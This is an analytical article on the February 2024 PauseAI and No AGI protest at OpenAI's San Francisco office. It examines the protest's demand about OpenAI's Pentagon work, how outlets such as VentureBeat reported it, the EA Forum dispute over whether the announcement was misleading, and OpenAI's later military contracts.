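Max and Elmore raised two different mechanisms. Max was talking about what OpenAI learns from the public's reaction, which a protest can affect directly by being a bad reaction. Elmore's phrase suggests that each project a supplier does for a customer makes the next one easier to arrange. She did not explain how, but presumably the two sides get to know each other and the company hires people to look after the account. A protest would do little about that unless OpenAI ended the relationship.

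Slippery-slope arguments are only convincing if there is no good place to stop further down. The new policy still prohibited developing and using weapons, which was a possible stopping place, so campaigners could have accepted the DARPA project and defended that ban. They would then not have opposed work that many people would consider worthwhile. Samin, for one, thought that securing open-source software and preventing suicide among veterans were both beneficial.

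The case for ruling out all military work is that weapons work is hard to define, as the uncertainty over targeting software shows. Outsiders can also tell much more easily whether a company has military clients than what those clients are doing with its models. Elmore told VentureBeat that she would be "so happy" if OpenAI ended its relationship with the military, because that seemed to her "a really important boundary". OpenAI had already crossed that boundary by February 2024, so the organisers were asking it to withdraw from military work, which is usually harder to achieve than persuading a company not to start.

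The organisers also had little evidence about where OpenAI was heading. They could cite one deleted phrase, a vague new rule and a spokesperson who would not clarify it. This justified suspicion but did not make weapons work look likely. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI later agreed to contract terms letting the military use its models in classified systems for "any lawful purpose", but nobody at the protest could have known that.

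### Whether the issue belonged at a pause protest

Even if both arguments succeed, and OpenAI is untrustworthy and drifting toward weapons, it does not follow that ending its work with the Pentagon would bring a pause closer. Habryka raised this problem in the comments under Samin's post. He had gone to an earlier PauseAI protest but stayed away from this one, partly because he thought its message was misleading and partly because he did not see what the military had to do with existential risk. He thought working with armed forces did not increase that risk very much. He did not see the recent changes as a sign that OpenAI had become more dangerous, and he would not have counted reversing them as progress.

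His point about the reversal was well supported. OpenAI could have withdrawn from DARPA's competition and still trained its next model just as soon and made it just as large. A campaign's smaller demand can be a reduced version of its main one, such as delaying a single model or capping the computing power used to train it. This demand was different because OpenAI could have met it in full and continued toward AGI at the same speed.

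Whether the policy change was a bad sign is more debatable. Elmore could reply that a company's willingness to drop one restriction is evidence of how it will treat others, including those on dangerous models. But this reply depends on the claim that the usage policy restricted OpenAI, which she had partly given up.

The organisers' announcement left out a possible connection between military work in general and extinction. PauseAI wanted an international agreement to stop development, and governments whose armed forces depend on AI would have more to lose from such an agreement and more reason to suspect their rivals of cheating. Max came closest to this argument in the interview, suggesting that protesters with "extra words" to spare could promote a pause and international cooperation. The argument would have given the small ask a clear place in the campaign for a pause, although one company's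 help with software security would still have been a small part of the problem.

Elmore answered Habryka with the remark about a foot in the door, adding that it was not so wrong to fear military involvement today "because you don't want AI weapons". That reason for opposing the work has nothing to do with extinction. In a later reply she defended the small demand because it concerned a concrete, recent change that protesters could publicise and press OpenAI to undo. She seems to have thought the demand was worth making for its own sake as well as useful for a protest.

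Habryka and Elmore judged the military work by different standards. Habryka asked how much it affected existential risk. Elmore had told The Inside View that an outcome did not have to be extinction to be bad enough to act on, and that she did not rest her case on extinction when she talked to the public. She told people that companies were making something very powerful without knowing how to control it. A company's quiet move into military work is another example of that problem to someone who sees it her way, but a distraction to someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives.

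Habryka's other objection, he wrote, was that if he went to future PauseAI events, people would use his presence as "social proof", or evidence of wide support, that OpenAI should give in on "some other random controversy". He thought there was something deceptive about that. Most protests with more than one demand have this problem, but it is more serious when the crowd is small and some of the protesters are well known to the company's staff.

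Elmore's replies to him dealt with his other points, but before the protest she had said that she expected people to bring their own signs and thought the event would be "kind of a grab bag about OpenAI", much less unified than its press release. Samin showed her his own sign the day before the protest, and she approved it. When a housemate lost interest in the protest because of its message, he told them that they could go and protest against OpenAI's recklessness without supporting that message.

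Elmore had put the military demand in the press release because she expected reporters to use it. The better it worked as a news peg, the more likely reporters were to describe everyone at the protest as opponents of military AI. A sign can make one person's views clear to people nearby, but it can do little about a news report based on the press release.

Samin wrote that three or four pro-Palestinian activists came because they had seen the announcement and thought that OpenAI's work for the Pentagon might be helping Israel. The small ask therefore did bring in new people, which Elmore had said hers never did. Anyone who counted the crowd as supporters of a pause would have included these activists.

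## The evening of 12 February 2024 and the press reports of it

Nearly all the evidence about the evening comes from three people who were outside OpenAI's office. One was a reporter for VentureBeat, which interviewed both organisers and published its own photograph of them in front of the building. The other two, Elmore and Samin, wrote about the protest mainly because they had fallen out over its publicity, so they described the scene only in passing.

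### Outside the office

The organisers scheduled the protest for 4:30 to 6 p.m. at OpenAI's headquarters. A PauseAI US statement that circulated in November 2025 with WIRED's *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices* located it in front of the company's "Mission campus". This presumably means OpenAI's building in the Mission District, not its later offices in Mission Bay. VentureBeat reported that the crowd gathered as employees were leaving for the day. Nobody recorded when the protest ended.

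The copy of the announcement on Longterm Wiki also listed a UK protest at 4 p.m. local time, for which the organisers had not yet chosen a place. None of the press reports discussed below mentions it, and it may never have happened.

In San Francisco the protesters appealed directly to OpenAI's staff. VentureBeat reported that both groups were "openly pleading with OpenAI engineers to quit their work" on advanced systems like ChatGPT, which could mean resigning or only moving to a different project. The protesters themselves may have been ambiguous, since Elmore had planned to tell employees that they could either leave or push for change from inside. The written announcement contains no request to employees, so the protesters added this appeal in person. It is unclear how employees reacted, since VentureBeat did not quote any, and neither Elmore nor Samin mentioned anyone from the company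 stopping to listen or argue.

VentureBeat gave the turnout as "dozens". Elmore and Samin gave no figure, and nobody seems to have published a count. Literally, "dozens" means at least 24 people, which would make the protest about as large as the one at Meta or larger. VentureBeat's photograph is of Elmore and Kirchner, so it does not narrow the number down.

PauseAI US's November 2025 statement also describes how the group runs protests. The group consults the authorities and the building's security staff beforehand. Volunteers sign an agreement to be nonviolent and obey the law, and one of them keeps the crowd from blocking the pavement. Organisers check the signs and reject any with words or pictures that could suggest violence, such as blood. They also forbid figurative language that might sound like a threat.

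Almost two years later, PauseAI US said that the February 2024 protest had met its standards on nonviolence and the law. It had a reason to emphasise this, because it was distancing itself from Kirchner when it made the statement. It was also describing its general practice, and did not say which of these standards it already had in February 2024. But other evidence supports its account of a peaceful event. VentureBeat mentioned no arrests, blocked doors or confrontations. Samin had many complaints about the protest, but none about how people behaved, and he wrote that most participants "were doing a great job".

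The rules on signs were meant to prevent threats, and nothing in the statement suggests that organisers also checked signs for accuracy. Samin wrote that "most signs weren't clearly wrong", which implies that he thought a few were, but he did not say what was on them. VentureBeat did not quote any signs either. The signs were what employees and passers-by saw, so without a record of them it is impossible to tell whether someone walking past would have thought the protest was mostly about the Pentagon or mostly about AGI.

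Both groups told VentureBeat that this would probably not be their last protest. Elmore called the protest a success the next day, but she wrote that she had spent part of what should have been a celebration in tears, after Samin sent her a draft that night of his criticism of the protest's message.

### Who came and why

Elmore wrote that she had a group chat for protesters, but that she could not reach everyone when she needed to correct a mistake, because some people had seen only flyers or public listings. The listings included a Facebook event and a dedicated website.

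Elmore had also promoted protesting among people already worried about AI. Samin recalled attending her talk on organising protests at EA Global, a conference for effective altruists, on 4 February. Two days later she invited him to a live audio discussion on Twitter about the OpenAI protest. People who came through these channels had probably heard the argument for a pause long before, while someone who came because of a flyer might have known only what it said.

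Samin is the only source on what brought people there. His observations are these:

- The three or four pro-Palestinian activists came because of what the announcement said about the Pentagon.
- He talked to three participants the next day, and all of them would also have joined a protest with a broader message, against OpenAI's race to build AGI.
- Most participants came because of the risk of extinction and not because of the Pentagon.

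Samin made the last of these observations in a later comment on the EA Forum, and it is the hardest to assess. He described the whole crowd but did not explain how he knew. If at least 24 people came, the three he talked to the next day were at most an eighth of them, and he did not say how he had chosen them. Samin works on existential risk, so the people he knew well enough to talk to may have been more worried about extinction than the rest of the crowd. The claim also supported his argument that the organisers should have gone back to a general message.

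Even so, he was probably right that most of the crowd came because they worried about extinction, since Elmore had recruited among people with that worry. But they may also have supported the protest's other demands, and Samin did not report how many participants wanted OpenAI to stop working with the Pentagon.

His remark about the activists is more specific, although he did not say how he learned their motives. Three or four activists would be more than a tenth of a crowd of 25, but about a twentieth of a crowd of 70.

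It is also unclear whether the military demand made the crowd larger. It brought in those three or four activists and put off at least two people, Samin's housemate and Habryka, though the housemate may have come in the end. These cases all come from one forum discussion among people close to effective altruism, where someone who stayed away was more likely to comment than a stranger who had seen a flyer.

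There is no comparable evidence about No AGI's supporters. Neither Samin nor VentureBeat said how many people came with Kirchner or whether anyone came because of his argument about work and meaning.

### The press reports compared

Several websites published their own versions of VentureBeat's report. The English edition of The Decoder, a German technology site, ran *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office*, and Jobs & Hire, an employment site, ran *OpenAI Deleted Ban on Military Use of GPT*. CryptoRank's *Protesters Rally Against OpenAI’s Military Ties and AGI Development* is a copy of an article from Cryptopolitan, a cryptocurrency news site.

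| Outlet | Headline | First grievance in the text | Reporter present? | OpenAI's side? | Cybersecurity work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | "Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI" | AI development | Yes | No | No |
| The Decoder | "Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office" | More advanced AI | No | General background only | Yes |
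| Jobs & Hire | "OpenAI Deleted Ban on Military Use of GPT, Swamped with Protesters…" | AI development | No | No | No |
| CryptoRank (Cryptopolitan) | "Protesters Rally Against OpenAI's Military Ties and AGI Development" | Policy change and military clients | No | No | No |

None of the four articles includes a response from OpenAI to the protest, and VentureBeat did not say whether it had asked for one. Any of the outlets could have quoted the company's January statement about the policy change, which was already public. The Decoder came closest to giving OpenAI's side, summarising Altman's views on how to define AGI and describing the company's Preparedness Team, which works on preventing catastrophic risks from its models. Readers could learn from this that OpenAI takes such risks seriously, but not why it had changed its policy or what it was doing for the Pentagon.

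The Decoder was also the only one of the four to mention that the Pentagon work was reportedly on cybersecurity. This detail was not in VentureBeat's article and probably came from The Decoder's own coverage of the policy change in January.

The other three articles reported that the Pentagon had become a client, but not what for. The wording seems to have come from the organisers' announcement. VentureBeat, which quoted other parts of the announcement, wrote in its own voice that OpenAI reportedly "took on the Pentagon as a client". Jobs & Hire and CryptoRank then repeated the claim. None of the three added what Makanju had said in Davos about the nature of the work.

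### How much came from VentureBeat

The Decoder, Jobs & Hire and CryptoRank all named VentureBeat in their articles. Small mistakes show that two of them relied on it heavily.

The easiest error to trace is in Kirchner's name, which VentureBeat misspelled as "Kirchener". CryptoRank has the same misspelling, which could not have come from the organisers' announcement because the name is correct there. Jobs & Hire has "Kitchener", apparently a new mistake made while copying the old one.

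VentureBeat quoted Elmore as saying that a similar thing was going on with "the usage policy [and military contract]", using brackets to mark the last words as an editor's addition. Jobs & Hire paraphrased the quotation without quotation marks but kept the brackets and the words inside them. It also misread the announcement, which said that the organisers would make their demands on 12 February. Jobs & Hire reported that they had announced the demands that day, although the demands were not new.

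CryptoRank's article says that the protesters' stance "was amplified by the upcoming AI Impact Tour in New York", an event held in partnership with Microsoft. The AI Impact Tour was VentureBeat's own series of events and had nothing to do with the protest. VentureBeat had probably advertised it on the same web page as its report, and whoever rewrote the report mistook the advertisement for part of the story.

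The rewritten articles did not add pictures of the evening either. The Decoder used a photograph from a different PauseAI event. It said so in the caption, but in German, so many readers of the English article would not have understood it. Jobs & Hire used a stock photograph of protesters.

The four articles therefore contain only one outlet's observations. "Dozens" appears in all four, but it is a single estimate. The three later articles also report nothing from Elmore and Kirchner that had not already appeared in VentureBeat.

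Outlets that rewrote VentureBeat's report also attributed one of its statements to the protesters. VentureBeat wrote that the concern was not just about jobs or autonomous warfare but about a "fundamental alteration of power dynamics and decision-making in society". It did not attribute this to anyone, and neither the announcement nor the quotations from the organisers contain anything similar, so it may have been the reporter's own summary. The Decoder wrote that the protesters "argue" this, and CryptoRank called it a "deep-seated fear" that they "express".

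The appeal to employees became weaker from one report to the next. VentureBeat described the protesters as pleading with engineers to quit their work on advanced AI. CryptoRank wrote that they wanted engineers to "reconsider" it. The Decoder left the engineers out and described a demand on OpenAI as a company, which is less personal and closer to the announcement.

The most important omission came from VentureBeat, which did not mention the danger that AI could end humanity. The organisers began their announcement with this danger, and Samin believed it was why most people came. VentureBeat and the three articles based on its report covered the protesters' worries about jobs, meaning and power, but not that many of them feared AI might kill everyone. The Decoder did link to two PauseAI guides on the protesters' arguments.

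It is not clear why VentureBeat left extinction out. The organisers may not have talked about it much in their interviews. Kirchner was mostly concerned with the loss of meaning, and Elmore had said before the protest that she did not rest her case on extinction when she spoke to the public. In the article she asked for a pause "until it's safe", but none of her remarks there explain what she thought would happen if development continued.

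### Which complaint got the most attention

Headlines reached more people than the articles did, and most of them were about the military. PauseAI's *Press Materials & Media Coverage*, a page where the group collects articles about itself, lists six items as coverage of the February protest. One is VentureBeat's report. The headlines of the other five are:

- "AI protest at OpenAI HQ in San Francisco focuses on military work" (Bloomberg)
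- "Stop working with Pentagon: OpenAI staff face protests" (ReadWrite)
- "OpenAI faces protests over military collaboration and AGI concerns" (PauseAI does not name the outlet)
- "AI protesters swarm OpenAI HQ in San Francisco" (Futurism)
- "Protestors surround OpenAI office calling for AI boycott" (NewsBytes)

With those from The Decoder, Jobs & Hire and Cryptopolitan, this makes nine headlines. Six mention only military work or mention it first. Only The Decoder's is solely about AGI. Futurism's gives no specific complaint, and NewsBytes's mentions a boycott, which the organisers had not called for in their announcement.

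Some headlines made the protest sound bigger than the evidence supports. VentureBeat wrote that people "gathered", but in the headlines they "swarm" or "surround" the building, and OpenAI is "swamped". None of these headlines gives a number, and a few dozen people would probably have been too few to surround an office building.

No headline included Elmore's main argument, that OpenAI's promises could not be trusted, though Jobs & Hire's came closest by mentioning a deleted ban. The argument appeared further down in VentureBeat's article, where Elmore asked what the point of OpenAI's policies was if they did not restrict the company. VentureBeat endorsed her argument, writing that she was "highlighting how frequently OpenAI has rescinded promises it made", although she had given only two examples, one of which was a set of rules for customers. Jobs & Hire repeated this as OpenAI's "pattern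 of retracting promises", and CryptoRank wrote that the company's changes of position had "eroded trust". The Decoder reported only the argument's conclusion, that governments or other outsiders should regulate AI companies.

The articles gave AGI more prominence than the headlines did. VentureBeat, The Decoder and Jobs & Hire all began with opposition to AI development and treated the policy change as an additional reason for the protest; only CryptoRank began with the military. VentureBeat wrote that the event was "in part" a response to the policy change, and The Decoder called AGI the protesters' "main concern".

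The coverage suited Elmore's purpose in using the small demand as a news peg, since readers who read past the headline could learn of the pause. VentureBeat quoted her demand for "a global, indefinite pause", and Jobs & Hire and CryptoRank paraphrased it. The Decoder wrote more vaguely that the groups wanted to slow or even stop AGI development, but it also mentioned the 2023 open letter.

It is harder to establish whether the military issue produced the coverage. PauseAI's press page has about twenty items. Six are labelled as coverage of the February protest, and no other protest has more than one. That is a good result for a crowd of a few dozen. But PauseAI chose which items to list, and some of the six may be rewrites of VentureBeat's report, as The Decoder's and Cryptopolitan's articles were.

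The protest also had the advantage of taking place outside the best-known AI company, less than three months after its board crisis. A general protest in the same place might have attracted reporters too. The Decoder's article shows that at least one outlet thought AGI was enough for a headline.

There is also some evidence that the protest's topical demand drew attention away from PauseAI's permanent demand for a pause in AI development. Three other headlines on PauseAI's press page, which the page does not connect with the February protest, include the permanent demand: protesters "demand a halt to training of AI models", "call for AGI pause" and are "fighting to put AI development on hold". None of the nine February headlines includes it, although The Decoder's includes the name "Pause AI". The evidence is weak, because there are only three such headlines and the articles may have covered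 quite different events, but it suggests that headline writers use the permanent demand when protesters have no topical one.

Elmore had expected most onlookers to learn nothing of the message beyond "Pause AI". That may have been true of people who walked past the protest and saw the group's name, but people who saw only a headline were probably more likely to learn that the protest had something to do with the military.

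In March 2026, Landymore's Futurism article *The Rage at OpenAI Has Grown So Immense* covered new protests that followed an agreement between OpenAI and the Pentagon. Landymore also recalled the military side of the February 2024 protest, when "dozens of activists thronged near the entrance" after the company removed its ban on military uses. He did not mention AGI, a pause or either of the groups. He was looking for a precedent for a protest about military work, so he naturally chose this part of the story. Futurism's 2024 headline had called the same people "AI protesters" and had not mentioned the military.

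## The dispute over whether the protest's message was misleading

Early publicity for the protest accused OpenAI of changing its charter so that it could work with the Pentagon, but OpenAI had changed only its usage policy. Elmore corrected the mistake before the protest, and nobody later defended the original wording. The dispute was about the corrected version, which Samin criticized on 13 February on the EA Forum, effective altruism's online discussion site. He thought it still misled people about what OpenAI was doing for the Pentagon. The argument in the comments lasted about four days.

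### The charter error

Elmore drafted the press release weeks ahead. Early on she quoted the real Charter in it, and from then on she called the usage policy a "charter" too. Volunteers proofread the text without noticing the mistake, presumably because it read naturally and was wrong only about which document OpenAI had changed. The organisers reused the text in other materials, and Elmore repeated the mistake in conversation. She later wrote that hearing herself say it had half convinced her that OpenAI had crossed a much more serious line. This may be why she believed, before the protest, that OpenAI's staff had voted for a Charter that ruled out military work.

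Elmore was horrified when she found the error, because the accusation could have slandered OpenAI. She spent hours tracking down where she had made it and who might have repeated it. She replaced the word in the announcement and added a note admitting the mistake. She also explained the mistake in the protesters' group chat and said the protest would go ahead. The correction seems to have reached reporters in time, since VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI* referred correctly to the usage policy.

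Elmore fixed the word promptly and openly, but she did not change the surrounding sentences, which she had written to accuse OpenAI of breaking its own principles. The phrase "ethical and safety boundaries" suits the Charter but is a stretch for a list of what customers may not do. She admitted in the forum comments that parts of the text had assumed OpenAI was being hypocritical and that she would have "scrubbed" them if she had been thinking more clearly. She had panicked, wanted to correct the mistake immediately, and was busy with logistics, so it did not occur to her to rethink the rest.

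Elmore also wrote that the mix-up made no difference to her demand. This is true of the demand itself, since anyone can ask a company to refuse military work, whichever document it has rewritten. But the organisers' announcement gave only one reason for the demand, that nobody could trust boundaries OpenAI revised out of convenience, and that reason depended on which document had changed.

### The corrected announcement, claim by claim

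The paragraph about the Pentagon is only four sentences long, but it contains several separate claims, and some hold up much better than others.

| The organisers' claim | How it compares with the January evidence |
|---|---|
| OpenAI changed its usage policy on 10 January | Correct |
| It did so "without any announcement" | Correct about the military line, though the changelog recorded a revision |
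| It deleted language against "activities that have a high chance of causing harm" such as "military and warfare" | Partly correct: OpenAI removed the second phrase but kept a general rule against harm, and the first quotation is inexact |
| "Then", on 17 January, TIME reported that the Pentagon would be a client | The order misleads, because OpenAI's work with DARPA came before the policy change; accounts of Makanju's interview do not support "client" |
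| OpenAI revised its "ethical and safety boundaries" out of "convenience" | An opinion about OpenAI's motive and about what kind of document the policy was |

The old policy, as The Intercept quoted it, prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm". The organisers put a looser version in quotation marks, changing "risk" to "chance" and leaving out "physical". The omission matters a little, because the heading about physical harm allowed a narrow reading of the old ban. Readers of the announcement would not have known that this reading was possible.

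A bigger problem is that readers can easily take the sentence to mean that OpenAI no longer objected to any harmful use. The organisers also left out "weapons development", which appeared beside "military and warfare" in the old list and which OpenAI kept, in slightly wider form, in the new policy. If they had quoted both examples and explained that OpenAI had removed only one, readers would have known that the company still banned weapons.

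The word "Then" suggests that OpenAI removed the rule before it started working for the Pentagon, but the company had joined DARPA's competition the previous August. Samin did not mention this, although it supports his complaint. The organisers could accurately have written that OpenAI had worked with a Pentagon agency for five months while its published rules seemed to forbid military uses, and had then removed the rule. That would probably have been a stronger accusation than the one they made.

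Elmore seems to have believed there was a formal deal. In the forum thread, she wrote that she had said OpenAI had "a contract with the Pentagon", although the company's January statements had not mentioned one. The announcement did not use the word "contract", but "client" suggests something similar.

The largest omission concerned the work itself. Nowhere did the organisers mention cybersecurity or the prevention of suicide among veterans.

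### What a reader would conclude

Samin accepted that the corrected announcement was technically true, a concession the evidence does not warrant, but he objected to the impression it left. He argued that someone who reads that OpenAI dropped a ban on "military and warfare" and then took on the Pentagon as a client will assume the company is working on military uses of AI. The three participants he talked to the day after the protest were surprised to hear what the projects were. Since people who cared enough to protest outside OpenAI's office did not know, a casual reader was even less likely to.

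A commenter called Jason made the same point by imagining that he knew almost nothing about AI safety, received a flyer containing the paragraph, and later learned that the Pentagon work was only on open-source cybersecurity and perhaps veterans' suicide. He thought he would feel that the flyer had been significantly misleading and would be unlikely to listen to the organisation again. He thought he would probably also think slightly better of OpenAI, and worry slightly less about AI safety, than if he had never received the flyer.

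Jason traced the false impression to two features of the text. First, the organisers did not describe the work, so an ordinary reader would assume it was more traditional military activity. Second, a sentence about harm and warfare came just before the vague phrase "the Pentagon as a client", and the word "Then" joined the two, so the reader would interpret the second sentence in light of the first. He thought the difference between a charter and a usage policy did not affect either problem. If he was right, Elmore's conscientious correction would not have prevented someone reading the flyer from getting the false impression.

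Jason also gave a practical reason to care. He wrote that people who decide both sides are full of "spin" will most likely do nothing, which usually benefits the more powerful side. He offered no evidence for this, and many people who read a flyer never check it. But the few dozen protesters were asking the public to trust them more than OpenAI, so they had a lot to lose from readers who did check. Other forum users seem to have liked his analysis, which has a score of 49 in a surviving copy of the thread, against 19 for Samin's post.

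Samin proposed as a general test that organisers should want people to become more willing to support a protest as they learn the details. He thought this announcement had the opposite effect. He cited his housemate's loss of interest, and he suspected that the pro-Palestinian activists might have stayed at home if they had known the facts.

This test is useful because it catches an organiser who leaves out the fact most likely to change people's minds, but the result depends on which details people learn. A reader might also have learned that OpenAI's spokesperson declined to say whether the new rule against harm covered all military use, or that the company's first explanation for the rewrite did not mention national security. Either detail could easily have made them more suspicious of OpenAI.

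Samin's own summary was selective. He wrote that OpenAI had changed the policies mostly to make them more readable. To show that the company still banned weapons work, he quoted a list of forbidden uses and attributed it to the usage policies, but the words are from OpenAI's press statement, which The Washington Times printed. He left out the rest of the statement, in which OpenAI said it wanted the update to allow discussions about work like the DARPA project. The omitted passage is the best evidence for the organisers' view that the deletion and the Pentagon work were connected.

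### Elmore's replies

Elmore conceded the most to Jason. She had not expected people to assume that the work involved weapons or combat, and she blamed the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of imagining how a text reads to someone new to the subject. She had thought a lot about the issue before choosing it as the small ask. Her proofreaders were also immersed in it, and none warned her that people would misunderstand.

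She was less willing to accept Samin's version of the criticism. She objected that he seemed to hold her responsible for every false idea someone might have after reading two or three paragraphs. She wrote that an advocate cannot keep adding text, because space is limited and many kinds of people have to understand it. She thought it would be confusing to explain that this particular work might be good when her point was that OpenAI should not cross the boundary at all. In her view, benign work with the military was a first step towards something more.

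This misunderstanding concerned the main fact of the story, and the organisers could have avoided it in a few words. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Ends Military Ban for Cybersecurity, Veteran Projects* (2024) appeared on 17 January, the date the organisers gave for the TIME report. Its eight-word headline covers both the end of the ban and the nature of the work.

Samin also quoted an alternative he had once put to Elmore. According to this version, OpenAI says it is collaborating with DARPA on cybersecurity, nobody knows whether it is also working on weapons, and its governance structure would not stop it from doing so. At 28 words, it is 12 words longer than the organisers' sentence about TIME, but it would have described the work accurately and summarised well Elmore's own argument that OpenAI's internal rules could not restrain it.

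Her argument that harmless cooperation could be a first step towards weapons is one of the organisers' better ones, but it needs the detail they left out, that the present cooperation is harmless. A reader who thought OpenAI was already helping to fight wars would have no reason to think about first steps. The omission suggests that the organisers had not thought carefully about what a newcomer would understand.

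### Whether a usage policy is a commitment

Samin and Habryka had another objection, which would apply even if the organisers had described the Pentagon work in full. The organisers wrote as though the usage policy restricted OpenAI itself, but Samin replied that it governed only how people used the company's public services. In his view, the old version would not have prevented OpenAI from developing weapons for the Pentagon under a separate agreement.

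Habryka gave his own website, LessWrong, as an example. Its terms might ask users not to send too many requests in quick succession, but that would not commit the site to turning away everyone who does. LessWrong has made exceptions for search engines and for people who build alternative ways of reading it. Habryka did not think he had promised never to change the terms, and he thought it "kind of deceptive" to present OpenAI's revision as breaking a commitment.

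The contract that OpenAI's business customers accepted at the time largely supports him. Under OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), customers agreed not to use the services in ways that violated the company's policies. OpenAI could suspend customers for repeated or material violations but did not promise to. It could revise the policies by posting a new version on its website, with 30 days' notice if it judged that the change materially affected a customer's rights or obligations. The terms also gave third parties no rights, so a member of the public had no claim under the contract when OpenAI deleted the military ban.

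The same contract makes Samin's version look too simple. It incorporated the usage policies even when a customer had signed an individual order form, and it included a clause about US federal agencies. A military office that bought ChatGPT Enterprise on these terms would therefore have had to obey the ban. OpenAI could have negotiated different terms or agreed to an exception, as Samin said, but someone at the company would have had to decide to. The current policy explicitly allows OpenAI to grant exceptions to particular partners case by case.

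Later reporting suggests that the military could get around the ban by using OpenAI's models through another company. According to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, unnamed sources told WIRED that the Pentagon had experimented with a version of the models through Microsoft as early as 2023. Neither side in the forum argument mentioned this.

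Even so, a rule can be a weaker kind of commitment than a contractual promise. Habryka's example is not a very close parallel, because a limit on requests mainly protects LessWrong's own servers, so the site can waive it without wronging anybody. OpenAI's ban was part of a rule against physical harm, and many of the people it might have protected were not OpenAI's customers. When a company publishes a rule like that, outsiders can reasonably take it as a sign of what business the company will accept.

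Journalists read OpenAI's earlier policy as a ban on military use. Semafor described the Pentagon work as a dramatic change from OpenAI's "previous ban on providing its artificial intelligence technology to militaries", and Bloomberg called it a departure from an earlier ban. OpenAI had encouraged this reading in 2023, when The Intercept asked about enforcement and the company replied with a link to the policy.

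OpenAI's January statement also suggests that the company thought the rule might apply to its own conduct. OpenAI said it had been unsure whether the old rule allowed its own projects. It could instead have answered its critics by pointing out that the policy applied to customers and had never limited those projects.

The statement supports a weaker version of the organisers' complaint, that OpenAI removed a public rule it saw as a possible obstacle to working with the Pentagon. It does not show that OpenAI broke a promise, because publishing a rule is different from promising to keep it forever. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* later criticised other AI laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies as safeguards in national security work. Elmore had made a similar complaint about OpenAI two years earlier.

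### Misleading or deceptive

Several people in the thread agreed with Samin that the announcement could mislead. Commenters agreed much less about the word "deceptive", which he used in the post and its title. One asked him to write "misleading" instead, because people usually take deception to require intent, while someone can mislead others innocently or through carelessness. For the same reason, Jason refused to say whether the flyer was deceptive. He was willing to judge how it would affect a reader, but not the state of mind of whoever wrote it.

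Samin first answered that he was accusing the community, not any particular person. His original post did not name Elmore. He argued that a community can act deceptively, even if no single member intends to deceive, when it has the knowledge to see that a message is misleading, expects to benefit from it and lets it go out anyway. Another commenter was unconvinced and told him that readers would inevitably think he was accusing someone of deliberately lying.

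The idea of collective deception makes sense for a company. If a carmaker's engineers know about a fault and its advertising department doesn't, the company can still be said to deceive its customers, because somebody there was responsible for passing the information on. Effective altruism is a loose movement, and no one in it was responsible for passing on information for PauseAI US's press releases. The word "careless" would have described the problem without requiring a claim about what the whole movement knew.

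Partly because of his private messages with Elmore, Samin later named her and changed the title to one that accuses "an EA" of using deceptive messaging. He says he warned her on 31 January that the wording might mislead people who lacked the context, but she says she understood him to be making a different point. They also disagree about what else they told each other before the protest, and most of the messages are not public.

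Habryka also called the messaging deceptive, but he didn't consider it especially egregious. He thought Elmore had been in a difficult position, having scheduled and framed a protest around something that turned out to contain important errors. He also thought that the courage and defiance needed to run a protest are hard to combine with rethinking its message. He still believed she should have reframed the whole protest.

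### Proposals to check public messages

Samin wanted the argument to lead to more than a verdict on one protest, and in his title he called for "mechanisms to avoid deontologically dubious plans". Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, and Samin counted misleading the public among them. He thought organisers should not even calculate whether a misleading message would do more good than harm. He compared such calculations to the reasoning that led to the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors.

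He deliberately left the design open. His suggestions included stronger norms against acting alone. He also suggested that outsiders with different backgrounds, perhaps organisations specialising in a particular field, check the final version of a public text, including late edits. He had already been doing some of this checking informally, and said he had persuaded the founder of another protest group to fix some "pretty bad claims", but he did not want the community to depend on him.

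A commenter called JWS objected most fully, asking whether Samin wanted the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations, to scan every related group's press releases. JWS thought Samin misunderstood how communities work. In JWS's view, people argue about what is acceptable, persuade each other or the onlookers, and then behave differently, so the forum thread was already the mechanism for changing behaviour. JWS considered the affair "a massive storm in a teacup" and expected the quarrel to matter more than the announcement's wording.

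This point has some merit. Samin himself removed a description of one organiser from his post after readers told him it might be misleading. But he made that correction after publication, and he was asking for a way to catch errors earlier. By the time the forum discussed the announcement, VentureBeat had already repeated the announcement's claim about a client.

A central check would also have had no authority over this protest, since Elmore did not accept that her organisation answered to the EA community. Samin replied to JWS that he was not proposing a central body to approve press releases. Few people offered the ideas he had asked for, and one commenter blamed the title and tone of his post. After something goes wrong, it is difficult to discuss who is at fault and how to prevent it next time in the same conversation. The commenter recommended reading about "just culture", an approach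 to errors in medicine and aviation.

Jason, who writes legal documents for a living, suggested also showing drafts to people from different parts of the intended audience, because colleagues who know a case well tend to share the writer's blind spots. He also suggested asking whether an opponent could reply with one true and fair sentence that would leave reasonable readers feeling misled by the draft. The announcement would have failed this test, because OpenAI could reply that it was helping to secure open-source software and still banned weapons, as it had been telling reporters since January.

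Elmore's remedy was to have her first employee review all communications, so that someone very familiar with the organisation's work could catch mistakes like the one about the Charter. That reviewer might well have noticed that OpenAI had not changed its Charter. But someone who already knew what the Pentagon projects were would probably have read "client" as Elmore did and seen nothing wrong with it.

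## OpenAI's military work since the protest

The protest's organisers called the Pentagon a client of OpenAI in February 2024. In June 2025, the company announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and in February 2026 it agreed to let the military use its models on classified networks. Elmore and Max had warned of something like this in 2024, when they argued that harmless cybersecurity work could lead to more military work and eventually to weapons. It is fairly clear how much OpenAI's military work expanded, but much harder to tell why.

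### Looking for defence customers in 2024

OpenAI spent part of 2024 finding ways to sell to the American government. In *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*, Lazzaro (2024) described a partnership with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps agencies buy from private companies with little paperwork. Forbes had reported that OpenAI hoped to get Defense Department work this way. OpenAI's GPT-4 also became available to defense and intelligence agencies indirectly in August, when Microsoft and Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military contracts, began offering AI services that included it in classified environments.

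Lazzaro noted that none of the Pentagon's 83 active contracts for generative AI named OpenAI, although the company could have been working under another firm's contract. The evidence up to October 2024 shows that OpenAI wanted military customers but does not establish that it had many.

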